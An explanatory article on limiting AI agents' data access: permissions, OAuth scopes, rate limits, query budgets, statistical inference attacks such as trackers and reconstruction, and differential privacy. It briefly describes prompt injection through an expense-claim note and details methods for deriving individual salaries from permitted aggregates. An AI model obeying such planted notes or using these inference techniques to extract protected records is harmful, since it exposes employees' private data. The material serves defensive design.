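# Setting Data-Access Permissions and Query Limits for AI Agents

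## What read permissions, rate limits and query budgets restrict

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by calling other software. It searches files, queries databases or sends messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. The data holder, the person or organisation that controls the data and sets the limits, must decide which data the agent may see, how often it may send requests, how much it may take in total and when its access ends. Most of the methods for setting these limits are older than language models. Time-sharing computers of the 1970s kept lists of who could read which file, and network engineers developed ways to cap a sender's traffic long before such caps were applied to AI agents.

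A hypothetical company of 20,000 people has two database tables. The staff table has one row per employee, with name, department, home address and salary. The expenses table has one row per claim, with the employee, date, amount, supplier and a free-text note. Employees type questions in ordinary language, such as "How much did the Leeds office spend on trains in March?" An agent writes the database queries, reads the results and composes a reply. A requester is any person, program or AI agent that sends a query. In this example the requester is the agent, and the employee never queries the database directly.

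### Who is asking, and what they may read

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) define authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting access to certain information. The company's database authenticates the agent by checking a secret key. The key shows where the query came from, but not whether the agent should get an answer. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two because they fail differently, since an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request.

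A read permission is a rule that authorizes a requester to see certain data. Its scope is the set of data and operations it covers. The scope of the expenses agent's permission could be the whole database, which takes one line to configure, or only the date, department and amount of this year's claims.

The usual guide for choosing what access to grant is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle therefore applies even when nobody is suspected of misuse. They also pointed out that when someone does misuse a privilege, fewer programs need auditing.

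Another of their principles is to refuse access by default. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually shows up quickly, because a legitimate user gets turned away, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access can go unnoticed for years. They also hold that the system should check every access to every object, even one that looks like a repeat of an access it has already approved. For agents, the natural place for that check is a gateway, which is software that sits between the agent and the data.

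Companies attach permissions to roles because writing rules for 20,000 individuals would be impractical. In *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) describe how administrators give permissions to a role such as "payroll clerk" and make people members of it. When someone changes jobs, administrators change that person's role without having to change the underlying rules.

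Databases can also restrict access to a table by row or by column. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a page in the manual of a widely used open-source database, a row policy limits which rows each user's queries return, so a manager might see only her own team's claims. A column grant limits which fields a user can read. An example in Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*, a copy of the same manual page, combines the two on a table of user accounts, where ordinary users may read every row but only the public columns. By default, a PostgreSQL table has no row policies, and a user with ordinary read access can read all of it. If a data holder gives the agent that access to the staff table and forgets to add a policy, the agent can read all 20,000 salaries.

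An agent that serves everyone from the finance director to the newest trainee needs a database account broad enough for the finance director. If the agent uses that account for every question, the trainee can read whatever the director can. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary lends its authority to someone who lacks it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorizing agents, proposes checking each action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited, at the time of the request, from whoever it is working for.

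Organisations usually pass permissions to one another as tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that the OAuth standard was meant to end, in which people gave outside applications their passwords. An application could then reach everything the password protected until the password changed, and changing it to shut out one application shut out all the others too. Under OAuth, the application instead receives an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. A photo-printing service, for example, can fetch someone's pictures without learning her password. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, advised in January 2025 that a token should carry only the privileges its application needs, and that the server holding the data should check on every request whether the token covers that action on that resource.

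Expiry only weakly limits how much a requester can read, because many OAuth systems also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for a new access token when the old one runs out. Scopes are coarse as well. Surapani and colleagues give the example of files.read, which doesn't specify the purpose of the reading, which documents are relevant, how many calls the agent may make or when the task is over. A task grant, a permission that is issued for one task and ends with it, is meant to supply some of these details. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that the agent's token specify the person it acts for, the task, the tools and destinations it may use, a budget and an expiry time.

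### Rate limits and the token bucket

A rate limit caps requests per unit of time, and the allowance refills as time passes. The common way to build one is the token bucket, which holds up to a fixed number of tokens and gains new ones at a steady rate. These tokens are counters, unrelated to OAuth tokens. Any that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. Each request removes one token. If the bucket is empty, the system can delay the request, drop it or, as some networks do, let it through marked as excess.

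Suppose the company's gateway gives the agent a bucket with a capacity of 50 and a refill of 5 tokens a second. The number of requests N that it admits in the first t seconds then satisfies

N(t) ≤ 50 + 5t.

The bound holds because every admitted request uses up a token, and the only tokens available are the 50 in the bucket at the start and the 5t that have arrived since. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves the general form, capacity plus rate times elapsed time, by tracking the tokens in the bucket plus the requests sent so far, minus the refill rate times the elapsed time. While the bucket has room, this total stays at the bucket's capacity, because refilling adds tokens as fast as the subtracted amount grows, and each request removes one token and adds one to the count of requests sent. Since the bucket never holds fewer than zero tokens, the bound follows.

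Capacity allows for bursts above the per-second limit. The documentation of KrakenD, a commercial gateway product, gives the example of a limit of 5 requests a second with a capacity of 10. A user with a full bucket can send ten requests at once without breaking the limit, and tokens then come back at one every 0.2 seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the company's limit allows 50 + 5 × 86,400 = 432,050 requests a day. An agent that fetched one staff record per request would have the first 50 immediately and the other 19,950 after 3,990 seconds, a little over an hour. If each query may return 1,000 rows, the agent can copy the whole table with twenty queries, all within the burst allowance. Deducting tokens according to the size of the answer, a variation that the textbook describes for network packets, would prevent the agent from copying the table in one burst, but the tokens would still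 refill, so it could copy the table over time. The limit protects the server from receiving more than 50 requests at once or a sustained load above 5 a second from this agent, but it barely restricts how much the agent can read if it waits.

Lowering the rate has limited benefit because it also slows legitimate work. At one token a minute, copying the staff table record by record takes about two weeks, but a legitimate analysis that needs 200 queries takes two and a half hours, nearly all of it waiting. Most users will give up on the agent well before the two weeks are over.

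*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes that if N senders each have their own bucket, their combined traffic can reach N times the rate and N times the burst. Ten accounts, each subject to the company's limit, can together send 500 requests at once and about 4.3 million in a day, so the total traffic allowed depends heavily on what the gateway counts as one requester.

### Query budgets

A query budget caps the total a requester may ask or learn within a task or period, and it does not refill before that task or period ends. With a budget of 200 queries per task, the expenses agent can make at most 200 queries, whether the task takes a minute or a month.

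*BAP-SQL* (2026), a study of agents that translate questions into database queries, places two kinds of cap on an agent. The first covers the number of queries executed, the volume of results and the work done by the database, all of which accumulate over the whole task and can't be recovered. The second covers how much text the model can hold in view at one time, and the agent can free up room by archiving or compressing what it has read. These caps limit computing work and have no particular connection with secrecy.

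A budget limits an agent's total access only if there is also a limit on how often a new budget starts. A quota of 500 queries a day is a budget for that day, but over a year it acts as a slow rate limit that allows 182,500 queries. Budgets per task have the same problem if the agent can open tasks freely. Wu (2026) acknowledges this in *FactGate*, a gateway that budgets what an agent's task may release. Each newly approved task starts with fresh capacity, so the approval process bounds the total across several days.

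A budget can count queries, rows or bytes, but Wu finds a problem with each. A query count ignores the size of the answer. A row count treats an average over millions of records the same as a single lookup, since both return one row, and a byte count changes with the encoding. FactGate instead uses what is in effect a disclosure budget, which counts the distinct facts revealed. Asking for the same salary twice therefore uses no more of the budget than asking once, and fetching a table in small pages uses the same amount as fetching it whole. *BAP-SQL* doesn't count a request against the query budget if a check rejects it before it runs, which is sensible if the aim is to save work. Wu counts refused requests against a separate allowance, because a refusal can itself reveal something about the data.

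### Overload, bulk reading and inference

Data holders use these limits to guard against three different harms, and much confusion comes from expecting a control suited to one harm to work against another.

Overload and cost are the most familiar risks that these controls limit. An agent stuck in a loop can slow the database for everybody or run up a large bill without leaking any secrets. Saltzer and Schroeder list denial of use as a security violation separate from the release of information, and note that an intruder can cause it even without being able to read any information.

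Bulk reading is harmful because of the amount of data involved. A payroll assistant may properly look up any one employee's home address, but a copy of all 20,000 addresses is valuable to a fraudster and cannot be taken back.

In an inference attack, someone works out a protected fact from answers that were each permitted. Suppose the agent may report salary totals by department but never an individual salary. Someone asks for the total in the legal department, then for the total among legal staff hired before 1 June. If only one person has joined since then, the difference between the two totals is that person's salary. Saltzer and Schroeder noted this problem, using a file of salaries as their example, but left it out of their tutorial.

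| Control | Overload and cost | Bulk reading | Inference from permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read permission | Little effect | Fixes the most that anyone could copy | Helps only by withdrawing answers that depend on the protected fact |
| Rate limit | The main control on request load | Delays it | Delays a long series of queries; irrelevant to a short one |
| Query budget, counted in queries | Caps the number of queries per task | Caps it only if each answer is small | Cuts off a long series; leaves a short one |
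| Disclosure budget | Indirect effect | Caps it directly | Limits the supply of facts, with no guarantee about what they imply |

The restrictions in the right-hand column are the weaker ones. The salary subtraction took only two queries, and a rate limit or budget that allowed just one would be unworkable. Wu says explicitly that FactGate limits the facts it releases, not what a requester can infer from them. Even for preventing overload, limiting the number of queries isn't always enough, because a single badly written query can occupy a server for minutes. *BAP-SQL* therefore measures the database's work as well as the number of queries.

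### What changes when the requester is an agent

Companies have given programs their own database accounts for decades. A nightly payroll report runs the same queries every time, so an administrator can read the code, list the tables it uses and grant access to only those. Surapani and colleagues contrast that stable program with an agent, which turns a goal into calls at run time and uses the output of one call to choose the next. An administrator therefore can't list the agent's queries in advance.

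Least privilege is harder to define for AI agents than it looks. An agent asked for the sales department's travel spending could request one total from the database, or it could read every claim, including the free-text notes, and add up the amounts itself. Both methods give the same answer, but the second exposes far more data. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make the general point that different plans for the same goal need different permissions, so the access a task needs depends partly on which plan the agent picks. A grant also has to allow some exploration, since the agent may only discover which table it needs after reading another.

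People work slowly and get bored, which limits how many queries they run even without a written rule, but agents don't have this limit. A clerk who runs one query a minute through an eight-hour day runs 480. The rate limit described above lets an agent run 900 times as many.

Agents also delegate, which means passing part of their task and access to other agents, as when the expenses agent starts one helper per department. If each helper gets its own bucket and budget, starting helpers multiplies the limit, whether or not anybody intended it. Wu's solution is to count usage by all of a task's descendants against one shared account. Scope should also narrow with each delegation. In Surapani and colleagues' example, an agent given the subtask of summarising should not inherit permission to write.

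What an agent reads can also change what it does. Any employee could write in the note field of an expense claim that the agent should include the directors' home addresses in its next reply. This is prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads that steers it away from its user's instructions. A language model may act on the note, whereas a payroll script would only copy it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision and never as the decision itself. An agent without permission to read the address column can't retrieve the addresses even if the model follows the note. If the agent has that permission, whether it discloses the addresses depends on whether the model follows the note.

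Two kinds of requester make these choices difficult. The first is an adversarial requester, which the data holder knows or assumes is choosing its queries to extract data or cause harm. It may well have a valid login, since Saltzer and Schroeder warned that an intruder can be an otherwise legitimate user.

An agent is opaque when the data holder cannot establish its aims. It may be sound, mistaken, manipulated by something it read, or misaligned, meaning it pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. At the gateway, 300 lookups across the sales department look the same whether the agent is being thorough, has misread the question, or is following an instruction it read in a taxi receipt.

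## What a series of permitted queries can reveal

Suppose the company sets its read permissions correctly, so that its agent can report counts and totals from the staff table but not individual salaries. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* describes releasing statistics as a setting where privacy is hard to protect even when every access control problem has been solved. The theorems on how much a given number of answers can disclose go back to the 1970s, and none of them depends on why the requester asks. If two totals together reveal a salary, they reveal it even when a harmless agent requests them to explain a jump in payroll costs.

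### Binary search

Ana is the only person who has joined the legal department since 1 June, and she earns £48,200. Salaries at the company are whole numbers of pounds below 131,072, which is 2^17. A requester who may only ask for counts asks how many people joined the legal department since 1 June and earn at least £65,536. The answer is 0, so Ana earns less than that. The same question returns 1 with a threshold of £32,768, 0 with £49,152, and 1 with £40,960. These four answers narrow the 131,072 possible salaries to 8,192, from £40,960 to £49,151. Each further answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers in total narrow her salary to a range of 1,024 pounds, and 17 give it exactly. In general, b yes-or-no answers are enough to recover any value that fits in b bits.

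The same arithmetic also limits the requester. A series of q yes-or-no answers has at most 2^q possible outcomes, so no strategy can extract more than q bits from it. The budget of 200 queries per task would yield at most 11 salaries to the pound, or 28 to within a thousand or so. Copying all 20,000 salaries to the pound would take 340,000 queries. A query budget therefore works reasonably well against bulk copying but doesn't protect Ana's salary, because any budget large enough for useful work exceeds the 17 queries needed to find it. The default allowance in Wu's FactGate gateway is just enough for the 64 threshold questions that recover a 64-bit value.

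This limit holds only if each answer carries one bit, and most database answers carry more. A count between 0 and 20,000 can carry about 14 bits. If the agent may do arithmetic inside a query, it can request one person's salary plus a million times another's. An answer of 61,750,048,200 then reveals that the first salary is £48,200 and the second is £61,750. A query budget therefore also requires a restriction on arithmetic inside queries.

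A requester with outside knowledge needs fewer queries. For example, one who has seen a job advertisement offering £45,000 to £53,000 for Ana's post needs 13 instead of 17.

### Minimum group sizes and the tracker

The counts above all concern one person, so the natural defence is to refuse any query that covers too few people. Suppose the company sets the minimum at ten. It also has to refuse queries that cover nearly everyone, or a requester could take the total for the whole company and subtract the total for everyone except Ana. The gateway therefore answers only queries that cover between 10 and 19,990 employees.

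Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* that this rule almost always fails. For instance, a requester can still subtract one legal department total from another. The department's 20 people earn £1,104,000 between them, and the 19 who joined before 1 June earn £1,055,800. Both groups are well above the minimum, and the difference is Ana's £48,200. The requester can confirm beforehand that the difference covers exactly one person by asking for the two counts, 20 and 19. The method is to split a description that fits one person into two parts, A (works in legal) and B (joined since 1 June), and then ask about A and about "A but not B". Denning and colleagues call the formula "A but not B" a tracker and credit the basic method to Jan Schlörer.

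Allowing counts but not totals doesn't help much. The requester can ask how many people in the legal department either joined before 1 June or earn at least £65,536. The answer is 20 if Ana earns that much and 19 if she doesn't, so the binary search works as before. The minimum group size adds two queries, the initial counts of 20 and 19.

A tracker of this kind must be built for a specific target, but Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker that works for everyone in the database. If the minimum group size is k and the database has n records, any group of between 2k and n − 2k people can serve as the tracker. The 3,000 staff of the Leeds office qualify. The requester asks for the total pay of everyone who either works in Leeds or is Ana, and then for everyone who either works outside Leeds or is Ana. Together, the two totals count Ana twice and everyone else once. Subtracting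 the company's total pay from their sum leaves her salary. The company total comes from two permitted queries, Leeds and not Leeds, which the requester needs to make only once. After that, each salary takes two queries, so a requester limited to 200 queries can learn 99 salaries, provided they can describe each target uniquely.

Raising the minimum is a poor remedy. A general tracker becomes impossible only when k exceeds a quarter of the database, which for this company means refusing every query about fewer than 5,000 people or more than 15,000. Even then, a pair of nested groups, which Denning and colleagues call a double tracker, works until k exceeds a third of the database. Above that limit, the database answers queries for less than a third of the possible group sizes, and trackers fitted to individuals usually still exist.

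A general tracker must exist if the database contains at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes of people and at least 4k records. With a minimum of ten, 21 job titles and 40 records are enough. Finding a tracker for one person can take more work. Denning and colleagues cite a medical database in which ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients, and trying every way of splitting ten characteristics could take 1,024 queries. A budget of 200 queries might stop a requester who has to search blindly, but it won't stop a colleague who knows when Ana started.

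The proofs assume exact answers, queries that can combine conditions freely with "and", "or" and "not", and a database that nobody updates during the attack. Live tables do change, but the changes can make individual records easier to infer. A requester who runs the same harmless-looking query for the legal department's salary total on 31 May and again a few days after Ana's arrival can subtract the first total from the second to get her salary, as long as nobody else's pay has changed.

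### Limiting how far queries overlap

The tracker works because its two groups have 19 people in common. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, asked what happens if the data holder forbids such overlaps. In their model every query returns the sum of exactly k values, no two queries may share more than r of them, and the requester already knows l values from elsewhere. They proved that the number of queries S needed to work out one more value satisfies

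S ≥ 1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r.

To isolate one salary, the requester has to make every other unknown salary cancel out, and a salary can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query brings in k salaries. At most l of them are known and one is the target, which leaves at least k − (l + 1) that must appear again. Each later query can repeat no more than r of them, and dividing gives the bound. For groups of 20:

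| Most values two queries may share (r) | Values already known (l) | Fewest queries that could expose a value |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 2 |

Dobkin and colleagues also constructed attacks, the simplest of which can be shown with groups of three. A grid holds six salaries, in thousands of pounds, with 30, 40 and 50 in the top row and 35, 45 and 55 in the bottom row. A seventh salary, the target, is outside the grid. The requester asks for the total of each row and gets 120 and 135, then asks for the total of each column plus the target and gets 125, 145 and 165. No two of these five groups share more than one person. The column answers add up to 435 and the row answers to 255. The difference, 180, is three times the target, so the target is 60. With groups of 20, the same construction takes 39 queries over 381 people, so the minimum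 number of queries is between 20 and 39. In a database of fewer than 210 people, a requester who starts out knowing nobody's salary can never work one out under these rules.

A data holder can use this theorem to set a query budget. If each query covers a group of 20, any two groups share at most one person, and the requester starts out knowing no salaries, 19 queries cannot reveal anyone's exact pay. Unfortunately, these rules would make the expenses agent nearly useless. Departments don't all have exactly 20 people, and an agent that asked for the first-quarter total and then the March total would break the overlap rule with its second query.

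The guarantee also covers only exact values. If 20 people earn £500,000 between them and nobody at the company earns less than £24,000, you can work out from that one query that none of the 20 earns more than £44,000. Colluding requesters can get around the rule completely if the gateway keeps a separate history for each. One asks for the total of the 20 lawyers and the other for the total of the 19, so neither history contains overlapping queries. Switching from totals to medians doesn't prevent disclosure either. Dobkin and colleagues showed that, without an overlap limit, 32 medians of groups of 19 are enough to determine somebody's value exactly, if all the values differ.

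### Refusals that depend on the data

A more flexible defence is a query auditor, software that keeps the requester's whole query history and refuses a query only when its answer, combined with earlier ones, would determine a protected value. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in 2005 that an auditor's refusals can also leak information.

Three directors, Bell, Costa and Dunn, receive bonuses. A requester asks for the largest of the three and learns that it is £90,000. The requester then asks for the larger of Bell's and Costa's bonuses. If that is also £90,000, the auditor can answer safely, because the requester still can't tell which of the two received it. If it is less, Dunn must have received the £90,000, so the auditor refuses. But the requester can follow the same reasoning, so a refusal reveals that Dunn received £90,000.

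Their remedy is a simulatable auditor, which decides whether to refuse a new query using only that query, the earlier queries and the answers already given. It does not use the true answer to the new query. The requester could run the same check, so they learn nothing from a refusal. However, the auditor must refuse whenever some possible answer would disclose protected information, even if the actual answer is harmless. It would therefore always refuse the second question about bonuses.

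For salary totals, the remedy causes fewer unnecessary refusals, at least if the requester knows no limits on what people earn. Whether two totals determine a salary then depends only on who is in each group, so the auditor can refuse the 19-person total without consulting any pay data. Unnecessary refusals are a much bigger problem for counts of a yes-or-no attribute. A count of union members among the 20 lawyers would reveal everyone's membership if it were 0 or 20, so a strictly simulatable auditor would have to refuse it even when the true number is seven.

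The minimum group size has this same flaw. Suppose a requester can pick out nine of Ana's colleagues by their job titles, and asks for a count of everyone who either is one of those nine or is Ana and earns at least £65,536. If she earns that much, the group has ten members and the gateway answers. If not, it has nine and the gateway refuses. With seventeen such requests, the requester can work out her salary just from which ones are refused.

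A budget meant to limit disclosure must therefore count any refusal that depends on protected data. Error messages and usage counters need the same care. Wu points out that when a gateway reports how much of the budget an answer used, the figure can reveal how much the new query overlaps with earlier ones. Simulatable auditing stops refusals from leaking information, but it still needs a pooled history for requesters who might cooperate, and it can't account for facts a requester learned elsewhere.

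### Reconstruction from noisy answers

The data holder can also answer inexactly. If 412 employees belong to the union, the gateway might report 409 or 415. Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors give little protection against a requester who can ask enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result for a database of n people, each with one secret bit, such as union membership. The requester knows everything else in the records and receives counts that may be wrong by up to a fraction α of n.

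With the 20 lawyers and an error of 5%, every reported count is within 1 of the truth. The requester asks how many union members there are in each possible subset of the lawyers, which takes 2^20 or 1,048,576 queries, and then writes down any list of members consistent with all the answers. This list classifies at least 16 of the 20 lawyers correctly, because it can miss at most two members and wrongly include at most two non-members. If it missed three members, one of the queries would have covered exactly those three people. The true count for that query would be 3, so the reported count would be at least 2, but the list implies a count of 0, which is consistent only with a reported count of at most 1. The same argument shows that the list can't wrongly include three people.

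An attack that needs a million queries about 20 people is not a practical threat. Dinur and Nissim's other attack needs far fewer queries but more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of n. *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) cut the number of queries to n, where n is a power of two. If the company's staff numbers run up to 32,767, each can be written with 15 binary digits, and unused numbers can be treated as people who are not in the union. Each query picks some of the 15 digit positions and counts the union members whose staff numbers have an even number of 1s in those positions. There are 32,768 ways to pick the positions, so the attack takes 32,768 queries. The requester can then add and subtract the answers in a pattern that cancels out everyone except one chosen employee. Because the pattern spreads the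 errors thinly, most of the noise cancels too.

The constants in Dwork and Yekhanin's proof imply that if each count is off by at most E, at most 36E² people are misclassified. With errors of up to 5, that is 900 of the company's 20,000 employees, so the requester gets at least 95% of them right. The company's rate limit would allow all 32,768 queries in under two hours. A budget of 200 queries per task would stop the attack unless someone can open 164 tasks and pool the results. Pooling is easy here because the requester can fix every query in advance, so the tasks don't need to communicate while they run. At errors of about 17, the formula is no longer informative because it allows as many mistakes as tossing a coin, though a requester might still do better than this worst case.

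Making up to a quarter of the answers wildly wrong doesn't stop an efficient attack, according to Cohen and colleagues, as long as the rest have only small errors. Dwork and Yekhanin describe another attack that targets one person at a time. If three quarters of the answers are within 5 of the truth, their conditions allow it to recover a chosen person's bit using 330 queries, with probability at least three quarters, however large the database is. The attack requires weighted sums in which some people count up to 330 times as much as others, which is another reason to restrict arithmetic inside queries.

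These attacks assume that the requester already knows a great deal about everything except the secret, which is realistic for an insider but less so for a stranger. However, the requester doesn't have to name anybody. Cohen and colleagues note that counts of people who share a few ordinary attributes, such as eye colour and month of birth, can be enough. Some of them carried out reconstruction attacks on Diffix, a commercial system for answering statistical queries about private data. Cohen and colleagues also report that a 2018 demonstration by the US Census Bureau on its own data led the bureau to adopt differential privacy for its 2020 census products.

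Preventing anyone from reconstructing the database is too weak a standard. Suppose the company computes every answer from the same random half of its staff and scales it up. No requester can reconstruct three quarters of the secrets, since half of them never affect the answers. Yet the answers could completely expose everyone in the chosen half.

### Differential privacy as a budget

Differential privacy turns the relation between noise and the number of questions into an account that the data holder can keep. Suppose D and D′ are two versions of a database that differ in one person's record. A method M of answering queries satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

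Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε (epsilon) at 0.01, changing Ana's record makes any given output at most about 1% more likely. If a requester knows every other record and thinks Ana is equally likely to be in the union or not, one answer can raise their estimate that she is a member from 50% to at most 50.25%.

The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which gives an average error of 1/ε. When ε is 0.01, the average error is 100 people. That is tolerable for a count of 3,200 employees who claimed hotel costs in March, but useless for a department of 20. Salary totals need more noise because one person can change them by more. If the calculation treats any salary above £200,000 as £200,000, the average error is £20 million, which is 2.5% of an £800 million payroll and about eighteen times the legal department's total pay.

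Each answer uses up some privacy. If a requester repeats a question 1,000 times and the gateway draws fresh noise each time, the average of the answers will be close to the truth. (Storing the first noisy answer and returning it again avoids that particular problem at no cost.) Composition theorems put a limit on the total loss over k queries. Under basic composition the epsilons add up:

ε_total = kε.

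Advanced composition gives a lower total for a long series, in exchange for a small allowance δ (delta), which is added to the right-hand side of the definition:

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 1,000 queries at an epsilon of 0.01 each, basic composition gives a total of 10. With delta at one in a million, the two terms of the advanced formula are 1.66 and 0.10, for a total of 1.76. An epsilon of 10 permits a factor of about 22,000 between the two probabilities, enough to raise the estimate about Ana from 50% to 99.995%. At 1.76 the factor is about 5.8 and, leaving delta aside, the estimate can rise to 85%. Both totals describe the same 1,000 answers with the same noise, so the advanced theorem gives a tighter limit on what those answers could disclose without making them more private.

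A data holder can use the formulas to calculate a query budget from a limit on total epsilon. If the limit for a task is 1, basic composition permits 100 queries at 0.01 each, and advanced composition permits 337. For fewer than about 30 queries, the basic formula gives the lower total. Choosing an acceptable total is harder. It depends on how much harm a disclosure would do, which no theorem can determine.

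Both theorems are useful for AI agents because they hold even when the requester chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. The guarantee also holds regardless of how the answers are later analyzed or what else the requester knows. None of the rules based on group size or overlap offers this protection. However, epsilons add up across requesters who collude. If ten requesters with a total epsilon of 1 each pool their answers, the basic limit for the group is 10. Epsilons also add up from one day to the next.

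Noise that protects a single row in the expenses table also gives less protection to an employee with many claims. For someone with 50 claims, an epsilon of 0.01 per row amounts to 0.5 per person for each query. Differential privacy doesn't prevent conclusions about groups, either. If everyone on Ana's grade earns nearly the same, an accurate average for the grade reveals her salary, even if her own record is missing from the table. It also can't be used for tasks that need one true record, such as telling an employee whether the company has paid her claim.

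### Free text

These results all concern counts, sums and other numerical summaries. A free-text note on an expense claim that reads "taxi to the oncology clinic" can disclose more than any salary, in a single query and without inference. Even the limit on bits gives little reassurance, because a 500-character note at eight bits per character can carry 4,000 bits, as much as 235 salaries at 17 bits each.

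The gateway can't protect the notes by randomly altering them if the agent has to quote them correctly. It also can't tell in advance which notes are sensitive by counting rows or queries. The protection therefore has to come from the read permission, which can exclude the notes or cover only those on the relevant claims. If the agent needs some notes, whoever controls it may learn everything in them.

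## Systems that narrow an agent's read access to its task

To answer "How much did the Leeds office spend on trains in March?", the expenses agent needs the employee, date, amount and supplier from each March claim. The expenses table doesn't show which office people work in, so the agent also has to look that up in the staff table, which includes home addresses and salaries. The agent doesn't need February's claims or anyone's salary, and it can probably manage without the free-text notes. A person could work this out in a minute or two, but automating it for every question is harder because software has to decide what the agent may read before the agent runs any queries, and then enforce that limit.

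### Where a system can cut access

Surapani and colleagues distinguish several levels at which a system can apply least privilege, from the tools an agent can see to the access it passes on to other agents. With rows and columns added, the levels for the train question look like this:

| Level | Limit for the train question |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | A database query tool, but no email or file search |
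| Calls it may make | Reading, but not writing |
| Arguments of a call | The month must be March and the office must be Leeds |
| Rows and columns | Claims by Leeds staff, without the notes; staff names and offices, without salaries or addresses |
| Fields returned | One total, instead of the claims behind it |
| Delegation | A helper that adds up the amounts gets no access to the staff table |

Hiding tools and forbidding writes do little to limit reading, because a single query tool with read permission can fetch the whole staff table. Confidentiality depends on finer limits, which *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues OAuth's coarse scopes express badly. *OAuthHub* (2026), an analysis of applications that connect to Google accounts, gives the example of Canvas. Canvas requests full permissions on a user's Google Drive, but it only reads from the Drive, and only when the user picks a file to submit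 for an assignment. Google's scopes don't separate data finely enough, so applications fetch the raw data and filter it themselves. If the application is an agent, the model may read everything before filtering it.

A credential can also be broader than the policy it is meant to enforce. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but issues a credential for sending mail in general, so the mail service can accept the credential as valid and deliver the summary to Bob.

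### Permissions on parts of an application

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data instead of tools. Each application represents its data as a tree. In a calendar, for example, a year contains months and a month contains days. A permission pairs a branch with an action, such as reading June 2026, and covers everything below that branch. If the company arranged its expenses by year, month and office, the claims part of the train question would need one permission, to read March for Leeds.

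When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and passes the call's name and arguments to a permission function written by the application's developer, which returns the permissions the call needs. For a call that reads calendar events from 1 January to 15 February, the function might round up to whole months and return permission to read January and February. AC4A then subtracts whatever the agent's existing permissions cover. If the agent may read only January, February is left over and AC4A refuses the call. A dashboard shows the user which permission is missing. AC4A checks each action separately, so permission to read never counts towards permission to write.

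In the main demonstration, a user gave an agent permission to read the calendar for June 2026. AC4A blocked the agent when it asked about July and when it tried to add an event on 29 June. The same permissions worked for an agent that used a web browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page with dark boxes before the agent saw it.

Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests on purpose, and they report no error rates, delays or task completion rates. Their case studies show that AC4A runs on real applications such as Outlook and Expedia, but not how often it would make mistakes in daily use. The most likely source of mistakes is the mapping from calls to data, which AC4A cannot check. If the permission function lists only January for a call that returns events up to mid-February, the agent also sees the February events. On web pages, any element without a rule stays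 visible, which goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default. A redesigned page can therefore expose data until somebody updates the rules. Sharma and Grossman consider the work of writing and maintaining these mappings the most significant practical limitation of their system.

Inference remains possible as well. An agent that may read only this week's calendar can learn about next week from an event marked "weekly".

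*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests enforcement more directly, by replaying the same requests under different credentials. The requests fell outside the agents' tasks and came from agents that had been exposed to an attack. A broad credential let 1,649 of the sampled requests through, while three kinds of task-scoped credential blocked them all. This is roughly the expected result, since a credential can't open a resource it doesn't cover, and the experimenters had supplied the correct scope in advance. In a separate test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, the agents got little useful work done.

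### The cheapest set of scopes for a plan

AC4A enforces whatever permissions it is given but does not determine what they should be. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates permissions from the agent's plan, using the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish.

The agent first submits a list of the calls it plans to make. MiniScope finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers the list and prompts the user to approve any that the agent doesn't yet hold. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always. The agent then receives a session token that works only within MiniScope. For each call, MiniScope checks the token's permissions and, if they suffice, forwards the call with the user's real credentials, which the agent never receives.

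The calculation is an integer program. Let x_v be 1 if MiniScope grants scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(v) be the number of methods (kinds of call) that v allows. MiniScope chooses the values of x_v that

minimise Σ cost(v) × x_v,

on condition that, for every call in the plan, at least one granted scope allows it.

A simpler rule would pick the narrowest scope for each call and combine those scopes, but this can grant more access than necessary. Suppose a plan has to list claims and list suppliers. A claims scope allows four methods, a suppliers scope allows another four, and a finance scope allows six, including both calls in the plan. The simpler rule grants eight methods, whereas MiniScope picks the finance scope and grants six. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorized by more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

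The formula is also flawed because it counts a method twice when two scopes share it. If the claims and suppliers scopes had three methods in common, together they would allow only five, but the formula would still count eight and select the finance scope.

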